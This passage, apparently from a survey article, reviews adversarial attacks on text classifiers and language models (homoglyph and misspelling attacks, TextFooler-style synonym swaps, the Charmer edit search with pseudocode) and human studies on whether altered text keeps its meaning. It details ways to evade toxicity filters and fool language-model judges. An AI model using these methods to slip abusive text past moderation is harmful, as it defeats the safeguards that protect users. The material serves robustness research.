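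Each description matches at least one implementation. QData's code includes the paper's edits and a homoglyph option the group added later, while TextAttack includes only the paper's edits. OpenAttack, the toolkit that supplied the baselines for ANTHRO's experiments, uses homoglyphs by default, with one fixed look-alike for each letter, such as a Cyrillic "e" for the Latin one.

OpenAttack's version lists swapping as an alternative to homoglyphs, but in the published source the swap setting calls a scoring function by mistake and gives it too few inputs to run. Anyone who used this code without fixing it could use only homoglyphs.

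There were so few variants because the program replaces one letter of a word with that letter's fixed look-alike. A six-letter word therefore has at most six variants. The five words had 31 variants in total, or about one per letter.

The 0% therefore shows that none of these 31 strings, each with one particular foreign character, appeared in the Reddit comments. This is unsurprising, because an ordinary English keyboard has no key for a Cyrillic "e". The 0% is not evidence about misspellings such as "Taem" or "Compter". The original DeepWordBug would almost certainly have scored above zero, since it can make many of the same swaps and deletions as TextBugger. It would probably have scored below TextBugger's 51.6% because of its random letters, but nobody has published the comparison.

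People do sometimes use look-alike characters. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced VIPER, gives examples from toxic comments, internet slang and fake web addresses. Many of the slang examples, such as "n00b" and "w!k!p3d!4", use easily typed characters that a fixed table of foreign letters does not include.

### VIPER and the difference between readable and normal

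VIPER's output can be easy to read without looking like anything a person would type. The attack replaces each character in a text with probability p, choosing among up to 20 characters that look similar. It doesn't search for important words and, in its original form, doesn't query the classifier.

Eger and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which characters are similar. The first draws every character as a 24-by-24 image and compares the pixels. The second uses the Unicode descriptions, so "Latin small letter a with grave" counts as similar to "Latin small letter a". The third is a handmade list with one accented substitute for each letter.

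*Perturbations in the Wild* says that VIPER's designers didn't evaluate whether the meaning survived, but they did run a reader test, and a demanding one. Six people with native or near-native English had to write out the original sentences from the altered ones. Even with p at 0.8, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average under every method. With the hand-made list they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% when the text had not been altered at all. (People make mistakes in copying, and by chance the unaltered set had fewer sentences with quotation marks, which were easy to get wrong.)

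Asking readers to restore a sentence gives stronger evidence that its meaning survived than asking them to choose between "positive" and "negative", because a reader who can restore it has lost nothing. Nobody could mistake "Ĉôļŭmbîâ" for a typo, but the test doesn't measure whether readers would find the text suspicious, because the participants knew that they were repairing damaged text.

The classifiers did worse than the readers. When VIPER used the Unicode descriptions to alter a tenth of the characters, 24.1% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score. VIPER chose those characters blindly, and more than half of its successes happened to include a word from a list of 20 offensive words.

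OpenAttack changes VIPER too. By default, it uses the hand-made list with p set to 0.3 and queries the classifier with up to 120 versions of a text, stopping when one gets the wrong label. With p at 0.3, a six-letter word has an 88% chance of gaining at least one accent. A reader would understand the text but see at once that it had been altered.

### How well ANTHRO works, and what readers preferred

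*Perturbations in the Wild* reports success rates of about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa for ANTHRO_β, which chooses from both ANTHRO's collected misspellings and TextBugger's generated ones. Having more candidates makes it easier to find a damaging edit, so an attack limited to misspellings that people have written should do somewhat worse.

NoisyHate better isolates the effect of the collected spellings because it does not search for the most damaging variant. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a large public dataset, used a BERT classifier to find the most important word in each, and replaced only that word with an ANTHRO variant drawn at random, favoring the rarer types. At a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective service classified 81.4% of the comments as toxic before the change and 67.2% afterward. A BERT model classified 55.7% of the altered comments as toxic.

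That is a substantial effect for one misspelled word and no search, particularly as Perspective by then withstood several older attacks.

The human studies compared ANTHRO only with TextBugger. Crowd workers and professional annotators judged which attack's text better kept the meaning of the original and, in a separate task, which text a person was more likely to have written. ANTHRO had a relative advantage of 50% on meaning and 40% on human-likeness. If the baseline is an even split, ANTHRO won about 75% of the comparisons on meaning and 70% on human-likeness.

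This is good evidence that collected misspellings read better than TextBugger's, and the agreement between lay and professional judges strengthens it. But the judges chose between two altered texts, so the one they preferred may only have been less odd, and their choices don't measure how often readers would take it for an ordinary comment. The comparison also left out DeepWordBug, so it doesn't show that collected misspellings read better than DeepWordBug's.

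### Real misspellings in the wrong place

A spelling that somebody once used can still be wrong for the sentence where an attack puts it. Ye and colleagues point out that ANTHRO treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other because they share a code and are one edit apart. "Heard" has the same problem as a variant of "heart", since it has the same Soundex code, begins with the same letters and is one edit away, and people have certainly written it. "This film has a special place in my heard" would pass all of the method's tests. A reader would probably still understand that sentence, but would be less likely to understand one that swapped "maim" for "mam".

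This is why people checked the comments in NoisyHate. Five workers compared each altered comment with the original, clicked on the altered word and rated from 1 to 5 how well it could replace the correct one. Of 2,120 comments, 1,707 remained after Ye and colleagues removed answers in which the worker had clicked on the wrong word. Of those, 1,339 (78.4%) were rated highly enough to keep. The other 21.6% failed in context, although each comment contained only one misspelling and people had written all of the misspellings somewhere.

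Workers kept 88.8% of the comments in which capital letters added a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans", but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters, such as "stupd" and "st*pid". Changing only the capitals doesn't help an attacker if the classifier converts its input to lower case, because it then reads "stuPiD" as "stupid", though people can still easily see the change.

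The instructions also shaped the result by defining a human-written variant as a spelling that internet users invent to avoid filters, attract attention or make a joke. They listed "coll" for "cool" as a change that people were unlikely to write, although it is an ordinary typo, since O and L are close together on the keyboard. The workers were judging whether a misspelling looked like one of these deliberate variants, so a high rating doesn't mean that the comment looked untouched.

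ANTHRO's sources limit where its collection is useful. The sentences it draws on contain a lot of abuse, so it should have many variants for insults and political names but fewer for the vocabulary of a restaurant review or a business email. Someone forging reviews would need a collection made from reviews. "Demokrats" might not stand out in an online argument, but it would look strange in the gas company's message about pipelines.

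Collections also go out of date. Ye and colleagues expect new variants to follow political events, online jokes and TikTok videos. A spelling that was common when ANTHRO's sentences were collected may later look dated, and the collection may lack the spellings people now use to avoid filters. A related tool, CrypText, draws variants directly from social media and shows how their use changes over time. This helps keep the collection current but doesn't help with the problem of context.

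### Ordinary typing mistakes

Deliberate respellings are only one kind of misspelling that people write. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) finds no agreement on what makes a misspelling "natural". Some researchers apply the term to errors in tweets and forum posts, others to mistakes by language learners or even by software that reads scanned pages. An attack that is realistic by one of these standards may not be realistic by another.

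Instead of collecting typos, a program can imitate how people type. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called MULTYPO. It replaces a letter with one from a neighboring key, swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, and puts more errors in longer words and toward the ends of words. Because these typos don't come from real writing, their realism has to be tested separately.

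Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences. Half had MULTYPO's errors, and half had the same four kinds of edit made without regard to the keyboard. English readers called an average of 10.0 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences natural, against 4.8 of the other 15. Some sentences had seven errors for every ten words, so having two-thirds judged natural is a fairly good result. The comparison suggests that a small change to DeepWordBug's rules, choosing a neighboring key instead of a random letter, could make its text look much more natural.

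Using only misspellings that people write would probably make the attack weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that language models handled keyboard-based typos better than careless ones, perhaps because their training text contained similar mistakes. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* reports that two much older types of classifier also did better on natural misspellings than on artificial ones. In both cases, the errors were placed without regard to the model's answer. An attacker can recover some of the lost strength by misspelling the most important words, as ANTHRO does.

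## Do automatic checks of meaning and fluency agree with human readers?

Automatic checks of meaning and fluency agree only loosely with human readers. Readers do tend to find that texts with higher similarity scores keep more of their meaning, but most attacks have set the similarity threshold so low that readers reject much of the text that passes. Nearly all the evidence comes from word-level attacks, which try to produce more natural text than misspellings. The checks work poorly on character-level attacks because they tend to penalize harmless typos and miss typos that produce the wrong word.

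### The checks in TextFooler

Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, complain that misspelling words makes sentences unnatural. Their own black-box attack, TextFooler, replaces words with supposed synonyms. It ranks the words by deleting each in turn, skips very common ones, and tries up to 50 replacements for each remaining word, starting with the highest-ranked.

TextFooler requires a replacement's word vector to be close to that of the original word. It uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which are ordinary vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The replacement must also be the same part of speech, and the altered text must reach a minimum sentence-encoder similarity. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) convert this minimum to a cosine of 0.878 in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. If several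 replacements pass and change the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest similarity. If none changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler's similarity threshold of 0.878 is higher than TextBugger's 0.8 with the same encoder. Yet when TextFooler attacked BERT, its finished texts had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.74 on Yelp reviews and 0.57 on AG's News. This may be because the published pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small losses can add up. A cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, and two such steps in the same direction make about 57 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.54.

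The sentence check also blocked few attacks. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB film reviews only slightly, from 13.6% to 11.2%.

Jin and colleagues had native English speakers, two for each task, judge 100 altered sentences from film reviews. The judges gave the altered sentence and its original the same label 92% of the time. They also rated how similar the two were, with "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0, and the average was 0.91.

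### Checking fluency

Some attacks use a grammar checker to reject any change that adds an error. The checker is usually LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules.

Researchers also measure fluency with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If a model gave each of the nine words in "this film has a special place in my heart" a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A lower number means that the model finds the text more predictable.

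Perplexity and grammar don't always improve together. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports results for TextFooler with and without an added language model. On Yelp reviews, the language model lowered average perplexity from 163 to 90 and the attack's success rate from 77% to 34%, but the average number of grammar errors hardly changed, from 1.23 to 1.21.

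A language model can also propose the replacements. Masked language models such as BERT are trained to fill gaps in text, so an attack can hide a word and use the model's top predictions for the gap. It can also leave the word in place and use the model's predictions for that position. Three well-known attacks, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, use one method or the other. CLARE can also insert a new word or merge two neighboring words into one. It accepts a word if the model gives it a probability above 0.005 and the text's similarity to the original stays above 0.7. BERT-Attack has a similarity threshold of only 0.2 and can replace up to 40% of the words.

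These attacks produce more fluent text by automatic measures. In Liu and colleagues' results for Yelp, BERT-Attack and CLARE had perplexities of 91 and 84, with an average of about 0.25 grammar errors per text. But a word can fit a gap without meaning the same as the original. For the gap in "this film is ___ good", a model might well predict "very", "really" and "pretty". All three are fluent, but they reverse the meaning if the original word was "not".

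### What the checks make of a misspelling

A string such as "hexrt" usually has no word vector, so a word-vector threshold has nothing to compare. Developers can train vectors to handle misspellings. *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (2019) reports better results on heavily misspelled words when training gave misspellings more weight, but the attacks described here use ordinary vectors. A sentence encoder receives either an unknown token or unfamiliar pieces of a word. Such strings were rare in its training data, so there is little reason to expect the drop in its score to match how hard the text is for a person to read.

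The fluency checks penalize misspellings too heavily. LanguageTool checks spelling as well as grammar, so it would flag nearly every misspelling. If the language model in the example above assigned "hexrt" a probability of one in a million, that one word would triple the sentence's perplexity from 50 to 150, although most readers would barely slow down.

Fluency checks reject many harmless misspellings, but they would probably accept one that forms a real word and reverses the meaning. For example, mistyping "not" as "now" turns "This film is not good" into "This film is now good". The new sentence has no spelling mistake or obvious grammar mistake, and "now" is a common word.

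### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, met the attacks' own constraints. Like TextFooler, GeneticAttack replaces words with neighbors in the counter-fitted vectors, but it breeds successive generations of altered texts and keeps the most damaging.

For each combination of attack and dataset, ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 100 successful texts. They saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

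These ratings are much less favorable than the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported, probably in part because the question was worded differently. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning directs readers' attention to the words that were changed.

Readers also disagreed with each other. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers. No automatic score can match human judgment very closely when people differ this much.

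In a separate test, workers saw a mix of original and TextFooler-altered sentences from film reviews and judged which ones a computer had altered. Their overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even though they were looking for alterations, they caught only 57% of the altered sentences, and they wrongly marked 18.6% of the originals as altered.

### Stricter checks

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter TextFooler. After asking workers about pairs of words, they set the word-vector threshold at 0.9, up from the 0.5 they report for the original attack (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7). They generated texts at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The sentence threshold uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so it isn't directly comparable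 with TextFooler's 0.878. They also added the grammar checker LanguageTool.

The table shows the results against BERT, including results from tests that each had one of the new checks switched off. Success rates are percentages.

| | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
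| Success, original TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| Success, stricter version | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Success without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Success without the sentence check | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Success without the word-vector check | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 |

Readers now mostly agreed that the meaning survived, and their accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But the attack rarely worked, because most of its original success had depended on replacements that readers wouldn't accept as equivalent.

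The word-vector check did the most to limit the attack's success. Without it, success on IMDB reached 87.1%, higher than the original TextFooler's, even though the sentence-similarity threshold was still 0.98. As with TextBugger, a few changes barely affect the similarity score of a long review.

The grammar checker made almost no difference, perhaps because it misses so many errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per item. Such misses especially affect the stricter TextFooler, because different forms of a word have very similar vectors and easily pass its high similarity threshold. Chiang and Lee observed that its replacements were often ungrammatical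 forms of the original verb. LanguageTool found no new errors in its texts, but the attack had used LanguageTool to select them.

### Better search or looser checks?

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler fooled an LSTM on 99.7% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97.0% for GeneticAttack. TextFooler's higher success rate may show only that it accepts worse text, rather than that it has a better search method. GeneticAttack required a word-vector similarity of at least 0.75, while TextFooler, according to Morris and colleagues, required only 0.5. A looser threshold gives an attack more texts to choose from, because it accepts everything that a stricter one would and more.

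To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with the same checks on the film-review sentences. With TextFooler's original checks, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and GeneticAttack's 95.0%. With the stricter checks, the rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%. GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often but needed more than 40 times as many queries. Tightening the checks lowered the success rate by more than 80 points, far more than the difference of less than 4 points between the search methods.

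The same caution applies to comparisons between character-level attacks. An attack that allows 30 edits should succeed more often than one that allows 5, so its higher success rate doesn't show which attack is better at choosing words.

### How a reasonable score lets bad text through

Hauser and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between both kinds of similarity and the chance that readers would accept a replacement. But problems arise when such a score is used to filter a large number of mostly bad candidates.

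Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack generates 1,000 candidate texts, of which 20 preserve the original meaning. An automatic check that is correct for 95% of both good and bad candidates would pass 19 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 that change the meaning, so nearly three quarters of the texts that pass would be bad. The attack then keeps the texts that fool the classifier, and replacements that change the meaning are often better at fooling it.

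Chiang and Lee's results suggest that good candidates are rare. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News, they looked up the 30 nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted vectors and compared them with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the same word. For BERT's guesses at a hidden word, the average number of synonyms in the right sense was 0.08. WordNet's lists are short, so some of the remaining candidates may be acceptable, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge them. But WordNet would have to be missing many synonyms for good candidates to be common.

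The checks also make systematic mistakes. Counter-fitted vectors separate synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, as intended, but they are poor at telling the right sense of a word from the wrong one. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable replacement for "recommend", but "urge" isn't, because it is a synonym of "recommend" in a different sense.

Sentence encoders have trouble even with antonyms. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even when they replaced as many as ten words with random common ones. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, attribute the problem to how many encoders are trained, which is partly by predicting words or sentences from the surrounding text. These encoders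 therefore have the same trouble with opposites as ordinary word vectors, and can give similar vectors to "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad".

Herel and colleagues suggest counting an attack as successful only if readers also agree that the meaning is the same. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of texts and readers accept 30% of the results, its real success rate is 24%. They found that readers rejected up to 70% of the altered texts. Their own encoder, which averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labeled data, raised the real success rate by a factor of 1.2 to 5.1. Some of that gain may not carry over to other tasks, because some of the seven classifiers, like two of the four models under attack, were trained to judge the sentiment of reviews.

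Hauser and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, estimating that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning. They showed people single replacements with a few words of context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. The average rating was at least "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's, despite BAE's sentence-similarity threshold of 0.936. For their estimate, they counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was acceptable, and took account of how many words each attack usually changed. If each replacement has an independent 24% chance of being acceptable, two in the same text both pass about 6% of the time and three about 1.4%.

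That estimate is probably too pessimistic about whole texts. One slightly wrong synonym doesn't necessarily change what a review says, and readers in Morris and colleagues' study gave TextFooler's texts middling ratings. The result for BAE is harder to dismiss, because its high threshold was supposed to guarantee the quality that readers said was missing.

Some of the difficulty lies in the task itself. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people write word-level attacks. A substantial number of these attacks preserved the meaning, but the human-written texts read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms.

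### A larger test with 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study of nine word-level attacks. All nine had fooled DistilBERT classifiers on film or service reviews of at most 50 words. The 378 participants each saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time. They labeled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four more altered texts, first alone and then beside the originals.

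The table shows the four attacks described above. The first two columns are percentages, and the last is an average on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 2.11 |
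| Originals | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |

BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than TextFooler but did far more damage to the meaning. Readers gave their texts the original label only slightly more often than chance, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct in many cases. This is expected from methods that look for words that fit the surrounding text. A single "quality" score can mislead because an attack can do well on fluency and badly on meaning.

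In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers who called a text computer-altered identified 45% of the changed words. Readers who were told how many words had changed identified 52%. Readers found texts with more replaced words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of replacements had no measurable effect on whether they chose the correct label.

The study's design may have made the attacks look worse. Participants knew that some texts were computer-altered, which invites suspicion, although the 21.4% for original texts gives a baseline. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the study than in an attack's usual output.

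Readers who compared the two versions said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new grammar errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's test and further suggests that a clean report from a grammar checker is weak evidence that a text is grammatical.

Dyrmishi and colleagues probably misread another of their results on grammar. They report, with some surprise, that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts they marked "yes" and 73.0% of those they marked "no", which suggests that bad grammar made them more suspicious. The same reversal would explain why readers seemed to find fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, while LanguageTool found more.

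Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded character-level attacks, arguing that people easily notice them and spelling checkers can undo them. The other reader studies in this section also tested word replacements, so their results can't be used to predict how readers would judge DeepWordBug's text. They do show that the automatic checks used by DeepWordBug's successors can't replace a test with human readers.

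### Recent attacks and language models as judges

Some researchers still rely on automatic scores alone. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, run several word-level attacks one after another until one succeeds. They accept a text if its similarity to the original is at least 0.9 and no more than 10% of its words have changed. They report success rates and the share of changed words, but no test with readers.

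Their own examples, each of which changes a single word, show why one is needed. The check accepted "smoothly speaking we 're in all of me territory again" and "coldly are now two signs", where the original presumably had "there are now two signs". It had rejected "harshly are now two signs" and "roughly are now two signs", which are just as ungrammatical. Any reasonable limit on the number of changed words would allow all three versions of the "two signs" sentence.

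A large language model might do better, since it can be asked directly whether two texts mean the same thing, whereas an embedding comparison only returns a cosine. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes supposedly harmless changes to text and checks them with Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. Across 313 pairs of original and altered texts, the model classified the meaning as unchanged for an average of 67% of the changes that should preserve it, and for 15% of a control group that added or changed content. This clearly separates the two groups, but the model still rejected a third of the changes that were supposed to be harmless.

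The detailed results are less encouraging for misspelled text. Changes to spacing and layout scored 100%, and a group that included typos, synonyms and dropped words scored 74%. Character changes such as odd capitals, accents, homoglyphs and invisible spaces scored low. Tran says the low scores are by design, because these edits alter the surface of the text but readers still recover the same meaning. But if readers do recover it, the judge is wrong about those texts, and Tran didn't ask any readers. The judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly be the same question.

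These results come from only six original texts, and newer models may judge better. The judge's verdicts on whether the meaning had survived had a rank correlation of 0.57 with an encoder's similarity scores and −0.37 with edit distance. (A value of 1 means that two measures rank the texts in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.) Edit distance was therefore the weaker guide to the judge's verdicts.

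Language-model judges are also vulnerable to manipulation by an attacker. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) cites several studies in which subtle changes to a text manipulated such a judge's verdict. An attack that used a judge as its filter would try many versions of a text and keep those that passed. Some of these would preserve the meaning, but others would pass because they fooled the judge as well as the classifier, much as the stricter TextFooler produced verb errors that LanguageTool couldn't detect.

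## How few edits are enough against newer models?

One or two well-chosen character edits are usually enough to make BERT misclassify a sentence, and about four are enough for a news item. Fooling Llama 2, a larger language model from 2023, took two or three edits. Models from 2025 and 2026 get most questions right despite scattered random typos, and a few can read text with an invisible character after every letter. But random typos are a much weaker test than edits chosen by a search.

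### How a model reads a misspelling in pieces

The word-based networks of 2018 replaced a misspelled word with the unknown token. BERT and most later language models instead break it into smaller pieces that are in their vocabulary. BERT's method, WordPiece, takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. In the examples below, from *Noisy Text Data* (2020) and *Adv-BERT* (2020), ## marks a piece that continues a word.

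| Input | Pieces |
|---|---|
| communicates | communicate, ##s |
| natuee (for "nature") | nat, ##ue, ##e |
| robustnesss | robust, ##ness, ##s |

BERT represents "nature" as a single piece, with an embedding trained on many occurrences of the word. It splits "natuee" into three fragments that have little to do with nature. The typo in "robustnesss" should do less harm because it comes at the end and leaves "robust" and "ness" intact.

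The fragments probably still carry some information. When *Noisy Text Data* fed BERT whole words, so that misspellings became unknown tokens, performance on misspelled text got even worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because some correctly spelled words, such as "communicates", also became unknown tokens.

An attack can succeed without producing an unknown token. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found no unknown tokens in the texts that DeepWordBug had altered to fool BERT, although the attack succeeded on 61% to 85% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Of the several attacks examined, TextBugger was the exception, with at least one unknown token in 17% to 50% of its texts. Different misspellings of a word now give the model different fragments, and some will mislead it more than others, so an attacker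 who tests many misspellings has an advantage over one who picks letters at random.

### Charmer's search

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built their own attack, Charmer, around such a search. Like DeepWordBug, it is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's scores. It looks for a wrong label among all the texts within k edits of the original text S:

{S′ : d(S, S′) ≤ k}

where d is the edit distance. To list the texts one edit away, Charmer puts an empty slot before, between and after the characters. "Heart" becomes

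·h·e·a·r·t·

which has 11 positions, or 2|S| + 1 for a text of |S| characters. Every possible edit now consists of changing what is in one position. Putting an "x" in place of the "a" is a substitution, emptying the position of the "a" is a deletion, and putting a "%" in an empty slot is an insertion. A swap takes two such changes.

The sentence "this film has a special place in my heart" has 41 characters, counting spaces, and 42 gaps before, between and after them, so an edit can occur at 83 positions. The film-review dataset uses an alphabet of 55 characters, so each position has at most 56 options, counting an empty position. That gives at most 83 × 56 = 4,648 texts within one edit, few enough for a program to test. Within two edits there are up to 22 million, which is too many to test.

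Charmer therefore makes one edit at a time and tries only the most promising positions. In simplified form:

```
S' = S
repeat up to k times:
    for each of the 2|S'| + 1 positions:
        put a space there and record the loss
    keep the 20 positions with the highest loss
    try every character, and none, in each of the 20
    S' = the candidate with the highest loss
    if the label of S' is wrong:  return S'
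report failure
```

Charmer uses the space as a test character to measure how sensitive the classifier is to a change in each position. If the position already holds a space, Charmer deletes it instead. The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. If the correct label is "positive" and the scores are 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative", the loss is −0.90. It rises above zero once the classifier prefers the wrong label.

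Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best of the first 1,120 candidates is "he%art", which lowers the score of "positive" to 0.58. The loss is now 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16, so the label holds. Charmer ranks all the positions again with "he%art" in the text, and the best second edit turns "special" into "s$ecial" and lowers the score to 0.31. The loss is 0.38, the label is wrong, and the attack stops with

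this film has a s$ecial place in my he%art

DeepWordBug ranks the words once, picks letters at random and, in its original form, never checks the label. Charmer ranks repeatedly, which helps with a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful". Once one of the two words is misspelled, the classifier depends more on the other, and the new ranking can reflect this.

Finding so few edits takes many queries. The first round in the example takes about 1,200, compared with about ten for DeepWordBug's ranking. For a 200-character news item and the news dataset's 82-character alphabet, each edit takes about 2,000 queries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the classifiers on their own hardware, where this took seconds. A company that sells access to a classifier could notice thousands of nearly identical texts from one customer.

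### The comparison with DeepWordBug and TextBugger

The table shows results for BERT on AG's News. Similarity is the cosine between embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextBugger also uses. Charmer-Fast tries only the top-ranked position in each round.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average edits | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.51 | 3.68 | 0.95 | 8.74 |
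| Charmer-Fast | 95.86 | 4.85 | 0.92 | 3.12 |
| TextFooler | 78.98 | 53.18 | 0.84 | 3.75 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51 | 11.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| TextBugger | 50.85 | 19.79 | 0.90 | 1.53 |

Charmer succeeded far more often than DeepWordBug and averaged less than a third as many edits (3.68 against 11.75). The averages appear to cover only successful attacks, which makes the gap more impressive. DeepWordBug's average comes from the 61% of texts on which it fooled the classifier, while Charmer's includes nearly all the harder texts.

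In a news item about a Kentucky company's grant to study peptides, DeepWordBug misspelled 16 words, producing "Comapny", "cFhemistry" and "bunlding" among others. Charmer changed the same item's label by inserting two letters.

The DeepWordBug in this comparison almost certainly differs from the 2018 algorithm. Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't name the code they used, but the original would have kept editing until it reached its budget of 30. This version averaged 1.64 edits on one dataset and fooled BERT with a single edit, changing "likes" to "yikes", so it must stop when the label changes. It also mixed swaps, insertions, deletions and substitutions in the same text. TextAttack's version does both. The comparison is therefore more favorable to DeepWordBug than one using the published loop would have been.

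TextBugger made more edits than DeepWordBug, yet its texts scored as more similar to the originals. Both results follow from TextAttack's recipe for TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues. The recipe can replace whole words, as when "talks" became "conversation" in one of the news items, and each such replacement counts as many character edits. It also filters candidates by similarity using the same encoder as this comparison, which partly explains TextBugger's high score. DeepWordBug has no such filter, which lowers its similarity scores but gives it more ways to succeed.

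Charmer needed even fewer edits on shorter texts. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), it fooled BERT every time, with an average of 1.47 edits. It also succeeded every time when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, with an average of 1.14 edits.

Texts that Charmer altered to fool one model often don't fool another. For news items, they did so less than 10% of the time, and the highest rate on any dataset was 55%. DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred well between the LSTMs of 2018 because those models all turned them into the unknown token. Newer models may each split the same misspelling into different fragments. Charmer also stops editing as soon as the wrong label scores slightly higher than the right one, so a small difference between models may be enough to undo the attack.

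### Are Charmer's texts plausible?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues treat a low edit distance and a high similarity score as evidence that an attack preserved the meaning, and they report no test with human readers. They reject perplexity for this purpose because harmless typos raise it. GPT-2, an older language model, assigns "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045, compared with 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad".

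Most readers will surely understand a whole news item with two edits in it, but even one edit can damage a word that the meaning depends on. Charmer changed "not" to "Got" in a sentence saying that the articles on a website "are not able to be searched". The task was to decide whether this sentence follows from another one, and the answer may well depend on "not". A reader might guess the original word, or might think the sentence means that the articles can be searched.

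In the Kentucky item, one of Charmer's two insertions turned "AP" into "AFP", which changes the news agency from the Associated Press to Agence France-Presse. The topic is still science, so the attack is valid, but the altered text contains a false detail that looks normal.

Many of the other edits look nothing like typing errors. Charmer most often inserted punctuation and symbols, as in "for$ce" for "force". An attacker who needed to avoid suspicion could restrict the alphabet to letters on neighboring keys, but would probably need more edits.

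### Llama 2

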